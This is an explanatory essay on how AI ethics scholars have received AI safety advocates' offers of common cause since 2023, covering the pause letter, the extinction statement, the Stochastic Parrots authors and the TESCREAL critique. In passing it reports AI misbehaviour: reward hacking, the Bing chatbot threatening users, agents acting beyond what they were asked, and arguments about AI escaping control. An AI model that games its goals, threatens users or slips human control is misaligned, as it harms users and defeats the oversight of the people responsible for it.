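# How AI Ethics Scholars Have Answered AI Safety Advocates' Offers of Common Cause

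## Two research communities and the offer to work together

AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study the harm that artificial intelligence can do. Ethics researchers study harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for. Safety researchers study how to keep highly capable systems under human control and how to prevent accidents or misuse that could cause catastrophes, including human extinction. The two groups have mostly worked apart, and since 2023 they have often quarrelled in public. During that time, safety advocates have repeatedly proposed pursuing both sets of concerns together. Some ethics scholars accepted, some cooperated on particular issues but otherwise kept their distance, and others refused.

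### What each field studies and where it came from

The two fields explain the harm that AI systems do differently. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers often trace a failure to an objective that the designers specified badly. Ethics researchers trace it to a sociotechnical system, meaning the software together with the people and institutions that build and use it, which carries old inequalities into new decisions. Fixing a badly specified objective is mostly work on the model, while fixing a sociotechnical system also requires asking who chose the objective and whose interests it serves, and the remedies extend to regulation, institutional rules and giving affected people a part in the design.

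*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces AI ethics to machine ethics (the attempt to build moral reasoning into machines), critical theory, science and technology studies, and research on algorithmic bias. It traces AI safety to control theory problems that engineers and mathematicians stated in the mid-twentieth century. The modern safety field owes more to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people as an existential risk (a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future). In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into a technical agenda of five problems: harmful side effects, "reward hacking" (a system scores well on its measured goal without doing what its designers wanted), supervision of systems too complex for people to check directly, safe exploration, and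 reliable behaviour in conditions unlike those in training.

Much of the safety field's money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Many of them are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority. On this view, even a small reduction in the probability of extinction can justify a great deal of present effort, because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Bristow and colleagues see a difference in values that would remain even if both groups agreed on the odds of disaster. Safety research leans towards utilitarianism and counts the interests of the greatest number, including future people, while ethics research gives priority to the people who already carry the heaviest burdens. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*,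 count the idea that all safety researchers are committed longtermists among the oversimplifications that persist because the two groups avoid each other.

AI ethics has its own conferences, including the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which both began in 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 942 papers from FAccT and 833 from AIES up to July 2025. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it. Its researchers publish at general machine-learning conferences and release much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to search the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to assemble a comparable set of 1,780 safety papers.

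Roytburg and Miller measured how rarely the two groups write together. They took 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by safety and ethics keywords, and built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Their separate percentages for safety and ethics reproduce that total exactly if one leaves out every author whose papers matched keywords from both lists, and those authors made up 51% of the network. The figure therefore describes how separate two committed groups are, with many authors in between, although keywords are only a rough guide to what a person works on.

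### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Writers often call the concerns of AI ethics "near-term" and those of AI safety "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that people use these terms inconsistently and that they don't capture the real differences in priorities. People usually call an issue "near-term" when it is also concrete, fairly well understood and tied to current machine learning, but none of those properties follows from when the issue arises.

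The timing implied by "near-term" and "long-term" is also doubtful. Bristow and colleagues point out that discrimination will not end soon and that loss of control over AI could do serious harm within a decade. They add that "near-term" can make scholars of discrimination sound short-sighted, while "long-term" is a flattering label for those who adopt it. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, wants to drop both terms. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, notes that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates were under ten years. Shorter forecasts also weaken the link between AI safety and longtermism, since a person who cares only about people now alive has every reason to fear a disaster expected in ten years.

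The names "ethics" and "safety" have stuck, though they are hardly better. Longtermism is a position in moral philosophy, and bias is a safety issue for someone the police stop because of a biased system.

### How the offer arose

Proposals to join the two agendas predate the public quarrel. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, urged "presentists" and "futurists" to reconcile on the basis of their common interest in AI. Baum thought the distinction worth drawing was between people who build AI for intellectual reasons and people who build it to benefit society.

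A year later, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) made the case in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page article in the new journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. ÓhÉigeartaigh was then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, so the invitation came partly from an institution concerned with catastrophe. They called the perceived disconnect between the communities a mistake and gave each side a reason to read the other. They argued that people worried about the distant future should follow present-day work, because today's policies, research directions and collaborations could shape what comes later. People working on privacy or algorithmic bias could use the first group's forecasting and contingency planning.

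This conversation among academics became a public one with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed early on. The count later passed 31,000. The institute's staff had written the text after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations. The remaining signatories learned of it only when they were asked to sign.

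The letter raises propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs before it mentions nonhuman minds that might replace us. It calls for audits, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. One of the studies it cites on the dangers of AI is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 FAccT paper on large language models, whose authors soon rejected the letter. The body of the letter doesn't mention discrimination, the oldest subject of AI ethics.

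Critics asked whether the Future of Life Institute cared about present harms at all. The institute replied on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which lists discrimination and bias first among harms that also include misinformation, damage to workers and environmental degradation. The institute called these harms "deeply concerning", thanked the scholars who had brought them to light, and pointed to its own support for measures against them, including the European Union's AI Act. It summed up its offer to work together by writing, "These are not mutually exclusive challenges." The offer has since often been phrased as "both-and" instead of "either-or".

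Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a second, much shorter text. Its single sentence said that the world should treat the danger of AI causing human extinction as "a global priority", together with threats to whole societies like nuclear war and pandemics. More than 350 people signed at the outset. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement's brevity left no room for other harms from AI, but the organisers explained in a preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might make this easier.

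The press release calls it crucial to address the harm that AI already does. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, spoke of facing misinformation and malicious use while also preparing for a threat to human existence. In other comments to the press, he named systemic bias among the urgent risks and said that societies can handle several at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" The published appeals in March and May both emphasised the extreme risks, and the organisers gave their explicit assurance about discrimination in accompanying remarks.

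### Four claims within the offer

Advocates of common cause make four claims: that present and future harms have the same causes, that the same rules would curb both, that the two communities can divide the work, and that attention to one agenda helps the other. A scholar can accept any of these claims without accepting the others.

Brauner and Chan (2023), two volunteers who had helped to draft the extinction statement and collect its signatures, made the fullest argument that AI's present harms and the risk of extinction have the same causes. Their essay for TIME, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, answered the objection they had met most often, that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. The technical cause, they argued, is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Their example is an algorithm that an American health system meant to use to give care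 to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need, and it discriminated against Black patients because institutional racism had kept spending on them low. The other cause is competitive pressure with little accountability. Microsoft, for example, rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority, which had replaced human judgement with AI in the name of efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty.

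Brauner and Chan argue that if the shared causes of present harms and extinction risk remain while AI systems grow more capable, competition will push companies and governments to hand over more and more economic and military decisions to machines whose goals nobody can guarantee. In their view, this could end in humanity's marginalisation or extinction. They concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk, and claim only that the shared causes leave much room for cooperation.

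A more political version of the argument, which some people in effective altruism supported, sets aside the technical root and names a single cause, the power of a few AI companies to make decisions for everyone without oversight. On this view, both groups should want to slow the research, reduce the hype and bring in public scrutiny, whether a language model is a "stochastic parrot", stitching together text it does not understand, or a step towards superintelligence. In the first case, the promise of general intelligence helps companies deflect attention from the damage they do now, and in the second, the same companies are risking everyone's life. This version concedes more to AI ethics than the TIME essay does, because its supporters say that the ethics scholars had the diagnosis broadly right from the start and that safety advocates ought to join their fight.

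Shared remedies need no shared diagnosis. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, writing for the legal site Lawfare, looked for policies that "doomers" and "ethicists" could each support for their own reasons. Both authors work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They arrived at a fairly concrete list:

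- more staff and expertise in government, with better pay and faster hiring;
- a science of measurement, so that tests of AI systems give reproducible results that marketing teams cannot pick over;
- independent audits, which the US government could require for some of the AI it buys, under a public board like the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies;
- a public system for tracking AI incidents, with powers to investigate;
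- disclosure of training data, internal test results and risk management;
- clear liability for developers whose systems do unreasonable harm.

An audit could uncover a biased hiring tool or a model that evades its operators, so people who care about only one of these problems still have reason to support it. Arnold and Toner also give a tactical reason for urgency. They argue that industry lobbyists go unopposed while the two camps "focus fire on each other", and a manifesto popular among investors already lists existential risk and tech ethics together under the heading "The Enemy". The Future of Life Institute had tried a version of this cooperation in October 2023, when it joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in an open letter calling for three US policies to address both current and future harms.

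Claims about dividing the labour require even less agreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sum up the simplest arrangement as "you handle fairness, we handle alignment", where alignment means trying to give AI systems the goals that people intend. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) based this kind of cooperation on an idea from legal theory, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who differ on first principles still settle a particular case. Judges, for example, may join in a ruling but disagree about why it is right. In the same way, AI researchers can back a policy together and return to separate research without first deciding which danger is greater.

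Of the four claims, only the one about attention reduces to arithmetic. Häggström treats safety and ethics as parts of a larger field, the study of what AI does to society. If the total attention the two receive is fixed, ethics loses whatever safety gains. But alarm about future machines may make people take the effects of AI more seriously in general, which would increase the total. Ethics gains whenever the total grows by more than the attention to safety does. Häggström regards the direction of the effect as an empirical question, and experimenters have begun to test it.

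### Overtures in 2025 and 2026

The newer offers came from academic researchers and the Future of Life Institute. In December 2025 Roytburg and Miller, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon and Emory universities, called for shared research programmes and venues. They pair topics that the two fields already pursue under different names. Ethics researchers ask for transparency, while safety researchers work on interpretability. Similarly, the ethics question of who is responsible for a system's decisions resembles the safety question of how people can supervise it. They addressed the paper to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional body.

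Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh followed in March 2026 with a narrower proposal. They observe that "bridging" can mean linking the communities, reconciling their moral and political outlooks, or working on the same problems, and they argue only for the last. The communities have different priorities and funders, so joining them might not be feasible, and a forced synthesis could deprive both fields of the independence that lets their researchers see different things.

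The Future of Life Institute meanwhile looked beyond the universities. In January 2026 it brought some 90 political, religious and labour leaders to a New Orleans hotel for a conference so secret that nobody knew who else was coming, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's agenda, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), dates the meeting to 26–28 January and credits the institute with the preamble of the resulting text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which appeared in March. The declaration would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. It also makes demands that a scholar of present harms would recognise: rights over personal data, legal liability for developers, limits on monopolies,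 and protection of children from manipulative chatbots. As in the 2023 letter, neither discrimination nor bias appears among the principles.

The endorsers include safety groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI, the American Federation of Teachers, the Tech Institute of the labour federation AFL-CIO, the consumer group Public Citizen, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a well-known critic of the AI industry, is also on the list. Häggström records that in 2023 she dismissed existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

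### What acceptance would ask of an ethics scholar

Signing a statement is the smallest positive step a scholar can take. It lends the scholar's name and standing to words that someone else has usually written. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute did not insist that signatories fully agree with the pause letter, and said of those who had reservations, "that's OK".

A joint paper takes months but gives the scholar a say in the wording. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh envision work that keeps the disagreements visible: debates between opposing teams, a shared definition of a problem that concerns both ethics and safety, and AI system tests designed by researchers from both fields.

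People who join a campaign push for particular laws alongside others whose other aims they may reject. Arnold and Toner want a coalition of this kind in Washington. The Pro-Human declaration has a mailing list and a companion site called "Protect What's Human", which is also the name of a national campaign for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute is spending millions of dollars on that campaign.

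Some advocates would settle for an end to public criticism. Häggström reports that safety researchers almost never complain about ethics scholars' work, but are frustrated by the insistence that talk of AI safety is pernicious and ought to stop. A scholar could meet that complaint by no longer making this claim, without changing their research.

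## Scholars who refused the offer

On 31 March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply to the pause letter, which had cited their paper *Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with parts of the letter but rejected it. That same day, the Future of Life Institute assured its critics that it took present harms seriously. Gebru, a computer scientist, had worked at Google and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Bender, a linguist, and McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington, and Mitchell was at the AI company Hugging Face.

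### What the four authors wrote

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, endorsed several of the letter's recommendations, particularly watermarks and other ways to tell synthetic media from real media, which they had proposed in 2021. They agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make the big decisions about AI. But they didn't want academics in the middle of an AI boom to make them either, because they thought most of these academics depended on Silicon Valley's money.

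They rejected the letter because "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed its recommendations. It turned the discussion towards "powerful digital minds", which they called imaginary. They wrote that such risks are the focus of longtermism, a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm AI systems already do, and they listed three ongoing harms:

- companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to create products that profit a handful of firms;
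- synthetic media is multiplying, which reproduces oppression and endangers the information people rely on;
- power is concentrating in a few hands, which makes social inequality worse.

They said the letter addressed none of these. That is correct for the exploited workers and the taken data, but too strong for synthetic media. The letter raised the danger of machine-made propaganda, and the four authors had just endorsed watermarks, which are a remedy for it.

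The four authors called instead for regulation that enforces transparency. Companies would have to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, disclose their training data and model architectures, and be accountable for their products' outputs. The authors also named groups who should have a say, none of which had a part in drafting the pause letter: immigrants who face "digital border walls", women forced to wear specific clothing, workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills.

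Finally, they objected to the letter's talk of helping society "adapt" to AI. They argued that the race towards ever larger systems is a set of decisions driven by profit, and that regulation can change those decisions. On this point they were closer to the letter than their tone suggests, since anyone who calls for a pause must believe that people can stop.

The two texts call for many of the same rules, and the four authors refused mainly because of the reasons behind those rules. They objected that the feared systems are imaginary, that talk of powerful minds advertises the companies' products, that it shifts responsibility from builders to machines, and that the ideology behind it is harmful. These objections do not depend on one another.

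### Are the feared systems imaginary?

The four authors did not argue in their statement that powerful machine minds are impossible or far off, but their research contains part of such an argument. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) deals mostly with the environmental impact of large language models and the biases in their training text, but it became famous for likening a language model to a parrot.

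In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) explains why such a system could fool people. Listeners and readers interpret words by considering what the speaker knows and believes and what that person must have been trying to convey, rather than simply unpacking a meaning that the words contain. They do the same with text from a machine, and so imagine a mind that isn't there. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender holds that today's chatbots, though far more complex, also manipulate only the form of language, and that claims about their "reasoning" extrapolate from scores on finite sets of test questions.

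Häggström complains that AI ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain where the case for it goes wrong, and that the few explanations they offer tend to fall apart. His version of the case has three premises:

- people can build a machine that far surpasses them in the abilities needed to take over the world;
- they could do so in the not-too-distant future;
- unless they make sure that its goals match human values, it may pursue other goals at humanity's expense.

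He supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude local search, and that it would be bizarre if such a search had found the best possible brain. A critic needs to reject at least one premise.

Häggström's complaint is fair to the 2023 statement, which dismisses the risk with adjectives rather than arguments. It is less fair to Bender, who does attack the evidence that present systems are approaching such a machine. But her argument shows only that fluent text is poor evidence of a mind. It leaves open whether a machine without a mind could do great damage. Someone defending a computer network against an AI agent, for example, does not need to know whether the agent understands anything.

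Häggström also offers what he labels as speculation about why the critics are unmoved. He suggests that many of them see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so find it hard to make sense of a disaster that kills everyone alike. This explanation does not show that the critics are wrong.

### The argument that AI does not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give different grounds for scepticism in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They published the year before the pause letter, so they were not refusing anyone's offer, but Bender relies on their findings. From a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, they selected 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused harm. In Michigan, for example, an algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud, and one of the accused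 had to file for bankruptcy. Some products attempted the impossible, such as detecting criminality from a person's face. Others were badly engineered, broke down in real use, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised.

Raji and colleagues concluded that people who discuss AI's dangers too often assume that the systems work. They called the fear of losing control to a highly intelligent machine "extremely premature". They argued that anyone who worries about a badly chosen objective assumes the industry can make AI systems carry out any objective it clearly states.

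Raji and colleagues made the same criticism of AI ethics. Much research on fairness tries to balance fairness against accuracy, which assumes that the unfair version of a system is accurate. Auditors of hiring tools check how many applicants from protected groups get through, but they rarely ask whether the tool can predict who will do the job well. Raji and colleagues described worries about both safety and fairness as legitimate but often premature.

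The cases Raji and colleagues collected establish that deployed AI fails in many ways, but not how often, because they selected the cases for failure. Their argument about control also has a gap, because a system that cannot carry out its declared objective may still be very good at pursuing something else. One of their cases is a hospital algorithm whose errors fell mostly on Black and poorer patients. Brauner and Chan told a similar story about health care to show what happens when a machine pursues the wrong target. Safety advocates therefore count such failures as evidence for their own view. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote after the release of ChatGPT that the leading AI companies "do not know how to control their AIs". Alexander thought this gave people who want less racist AI a reason to join forces with people who fear being killed by machines.

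Advances in AI have since made three factual premises of the sceptical case outdated. As of late 2026, agents can carry out long software tasks with little supervision, so it is no longer plausible that the industry cannot make AI systems pursue demanding objectives. AI systems have also found new mathematical proofs. Bender's objection to extrapolating from test scores does not apply to a proof that a computer has checked step by step, because the proof is correct whether or not the system that found it understands it. Developers have also recorded their own agents misbehaving in ways nobody requested. The worry that capable systems may act against their developers' wishes is therefore no longer hypothetical, though these incidents fall far short of a takeover.

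This progress does not show that every product sold as AI works. Bender points out that the label covers unrelated technologies, which lets salespeople use the prestige of chatbots to sell something else. A language model's ability to prove theorems is no evidence that a welfare agency's fraud detector works, and Raji and colleagues' demand that sellers show their products work is as reasonable as it was in 2022.

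### Warnings as advertising

Gebru argues that AI companies warn about dangerous machines because the warnings are good for business. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, an interview with Duran (2026) published on 5 November, she said that "magical machine gods don't exist" and that the alarm carried a "coded message" that the technology would bring utopia if the right people controlled it and the apocalypse if anyone else did. She linked the latest warnings to the stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning and to the defence contracts they wanted.

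Bender and Alex Hanna, who host a podcast about AI hype, wrote a book on the commercial argument, *The AI Con*. The notes for their radio interview, Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025), present the book as a guide to seeing through the hype and pushing back. In her encyclopedia article, Bender describes how the con works. A program that imitates language creates the illusion of a thinking being. Because it can produce plausible text on almost any subject, companies can sell it as a nearly finished solution in many fields, and the shared label "AI" extends the illusion to products that have nothing to do with language. Bender says the illusion has been effective at attracting investors, and cites an estimate that private AI investment reached $150.79 billion in 2024, up 26% from the year before.

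Companies' incentive to exaggerate does not show that any particular warning is false. The pause letter is also an unlikely form of advertising, since it called for laboratories to stop training their next products. Many people who issue warnings have no product to sell.

Some critics who share Gebru's distaste for the movement still think its members mean what they say. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman wrote in Prospect that both the "doomers", who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and the "accelerationists", who want to build it faster, sincerely believe that their proposals could affect countless future people. Duran, who called the narrative self-serving, also said that its promoters already had an apocalyptic mindset and saw themselves as heroes, which suggests that they could believe the narrative even while profiting from it.

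Gebru's version has another weakness. She told Duran that the companies had amplified their warnings because they were about to go public, and also that they were now using the warnings as an excuse not to go public. If the same motive explains both choices, neither choice is evidence for it. Two weeks later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender raised a more modest concern, according to KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026). She was concerned that AI companies could use their new capital to steer government officials towards hypothetical dangers. Her claim about lobbying could be true even if the dangers are real.

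### Who answers for what a machine does

The four authors also objected in 2023 to language that treats AI systems as agents, because accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". Bender has since described how organisations use software to avoid blame. Because many people create, buy and operate a system, no single person seems responsible for it. Software licences deny liability, users accept bugs as normal, and the computer is easy to blame. In other cases the blame falls on the person nearest to the accident, such as the safety driver of a self-driving car, rather than on the company that built the car.

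Bender cites Albania, whose prime minister announced in September 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide on public tenders, with the stated aim of preventing corruption. Bender argues that such decisions almost certainly require judgement, and that officials who let a machine make them are shirking a duty they were elected to perform.

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) propose more careful wording as part of the remedy. They advise writers to describe what people build a system to do and what they use it for, and to attribute actions to those people. They concede that some of the resulting phrases are clunky.

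This objection applies to some of the safety movement's rhetoric but to very little of its policy. In its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for liability for harm caused by AI, and the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* would also hold developers legally liable. The objection still holds when machines are more capable. When an agent does something nobody told it to do, its developer has an obvious excuse, so a firm rule that builders answer for their products matters more than it did for a chatbot that only produced text. But avoiding verbs of action is harder in such cases, because an investigator who needs to know why an agent broke into a system has to describe the steps the agent took as well as the choices of the company that deployed it.

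### The TESCREAL argument

The remark about a dangerous ideology grew into a separate theory. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who had been a longtermist for years, were writing a paper on the ideas behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. They coined the acronym TESCREAL because the same people kept turning up in several movements, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation between them. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, had close ties to the Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

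The letters stand for seven currents of thought:

- transhumanism, which would use technology to enhance the human organism radically;
- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement;
- Singularitarianism, which expects machines to improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence;
- Cosmism, which adds the colonisation and re-engineering of space;
- Rationalism, a community devoted to better reasoning;
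- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres begin their argument with the history of eugenics. Eugenicists in the early twentieth century tried to breed better people by controlling who had children, and some of them developed transhumanism, which proposed to go further and create a superior species. Genetic engineering later offered a way to alter people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres call the movements that embraced such methods a second wave of eugenics. They also say the old prejudices survived. Torres points to leading longtermists who approvingly cite Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a "noted racist".

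Gebru and Torres then connect this history to AI. According to Jaiswal's summary of their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they see the promise of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". Torres told the Truthdig audience that doomers and accelerationists imagine the same future of digital minds and space colonies, and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Häggström reports that Torres also expects safety advocates to join the race once they believe they have solved the problem of control. If Torres is right, an ethics scholar who accepts their offer is helping people whose final goal is to build AGI.

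On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page about their paper, Gebru and Torres argue that discriminatory attitudes inherited from eugenics remain widespread in the movement to build AGI and result in "systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power". The claim that these attitudes result in harmful systems is the weakest part of the argument. Offensive remarks by prominent members are evidence about those members, but do not by themselves show that the remarks shaped any product. Bender, Gebru and colleagues had already given a simpler explanation in 2021, one that does not depend on developers' attitudes: large collections of internet text overrepresent dominant viewpoints, so models trained on them reproduce those views.

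In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan grants that the acronym is useful to outsiders because Silicon Valley's factions share assumptions they rarely state, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven views it names holds them all, when many effective altruists who fear advanced AI are not transhumanists. Gebru made a similar leap in May 2023. After Yoshua Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom, Gebru announced that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle, People of Color in Tech (2023) reported.

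Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual and has little to do with philosophy. Someone who believes that AI might wipe out humanity within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Häggström is harsher and calls the historical work "grievance archaeology". He also accuses Gebru and Torres of truncating a quotation in which Geoffrey Hinton called machines that replace humanity a more serious threat than bias. They left out the end of the sentence, where Hinton said that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

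The origins of an idea do not settle whether it is true. If AI can escape human control, it can do so regardless of what the first transhumanists believed about heredity. Those origins have some bearing on whether ethics scholars should trust the people who make the offer. Häggström concedes that Torres has a point about trust, since the heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and kept racing to build more powerful AI. But conduct is better evidence of a potential ally's intentions than intellectual lineage, and safety advocates include both people who run the companies and people who campaign to stop them.

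One argument in the TESCREAL paper does not depend on its historical claims. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers cannot make a system safe without defining what it is for, because they cannot design tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. They want developers to build well-defined systems for particular purposes. Safety researchers also have trouble testing general systems, and those who want to prohibit superintelligence could adopt this argument unchanged. The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause, while Torres, as Brennan notes, supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one.

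### Objections that do not depend on capability

The complaints about labour, data and concentrated power would still be valid even if every forecast of the safety movement came true. Bender cites an estimate that data work makes up about 80% of the effort to create a machine-learning product. Companies pay very low wages for much of this work, and they take text and artwork from the internet without paying. Demand for data work has persisted as the models have improved. In late 2025 Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI laboratories with doctors, lawyers and physicists for such tasks, reached a valuation of $10 billion.

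Better AI does change the complaint about labour. Some of Bender's examples concern people who secretly do the work of a supposedly automatic system, such as the workers in India behind Amazon's checkout-free shops. When the system works, that deception is unnecessary, but the jobs themselves are at risk. Bender already describes translators who have lost work and been offered less pay to correct machine translations. She also told KIRO 7 about people who lose their jobs "because their boss says a machine can do their job", which can happen whether or not the boss is right.

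Concentrated power becomes a more serious concern as AI improves. If a few firms own machines that can do most intellectual work, they will have far more power than firms that own unreliable chatbots. Bender likens the AI companies to empires that extract resources, exploit labour and watch the people they control. She cites figures of $26 billion for global investment in data centres in 2023 and $57 billion in 2024. The refusers could concede that AI has become highly capable without weakening their argument about concentrated power.

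### Where the refusers stood in 2025 and 2026

Most of them have not made that concession. In January 2026, Bender still maintained that none of the technologies sold as AI lives up to the "fantastical but ill-defined claims" made for them. In November she asked regulators to attend to the "real harms" to labour, the environment, education and health care. Hanna shares the argument of *The AI Con* and its emphasis on hype. Gebru focuses more on the billionaires behind the industry and their beliefs. She told Duran that when journalists ask how she knows that machine gods don't exist, she replies that she is not the person they should be asking. That is a reasonable answer to someone who claims to have built a god, but safety advocates claim that companies may soon build something dangerous, and critics have to address the evidence that now exists for that claim.

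In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) makes the narrower claim that “stochastic parrot” names a mistake in reasoning: people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that language models, which produce fluent language, are intelligent. That inference is invalid, and it would remain invalid even if other evidence showed that a later model was intelligent. Read this way, the phrase sets no limit on what AI can do.

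Other writers also disagree about how well the phrase "stochastic parrots" still applies. According to The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), it described models from a time when fine-tuning for specific tasks had barely begun, and those models were nothing like today's. A forum essay, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, calls the critique refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others, and attributes the confusion to the lack of a clear definition. Salvaggio (2026), a critic sympathetic to the 2021 paper, calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and recommends Mitchell's essay. In Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, Salvaggio prefers "stochastic flocks" to "parrots" for systems made of several cooperating agents.

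Meredith Whittaker has moved furthest in practice. She mocked existential risk in 2023 but endorsed the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* in 2026. Her endorsement does not necessarily mean she now fears human extinction, since a critic of the AI industry can support the declaration for its demands on personal data and monopolies.

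## Scholars who cooperated on some matters and kept their distance

Whittaker's endorsement is an example of a middle course that several scholars of AI's present harms have taken since 2023. They support a measure they think is good in itself, without adopting the forecasts or priorities of the safety advocates who also support it. Some avoid the name "AI safety", while others use it and try to widen what it covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) states the general principle that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, whether it concerns superhuman machines or bias and privacy. The middle course overlaps with what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence, in which the two groups share venues but keep separate agendas. But the scholars who took the middle course have often argued openly with their partners.

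### Lazar and Nelson's conditions

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published "AI safety on whose terms?" in the journal *Science*. Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was already familiar with a broad definition of safety. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published while she worked there, dealt with discrimination and bias under the heading "Safe and Effective Systems", as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out.

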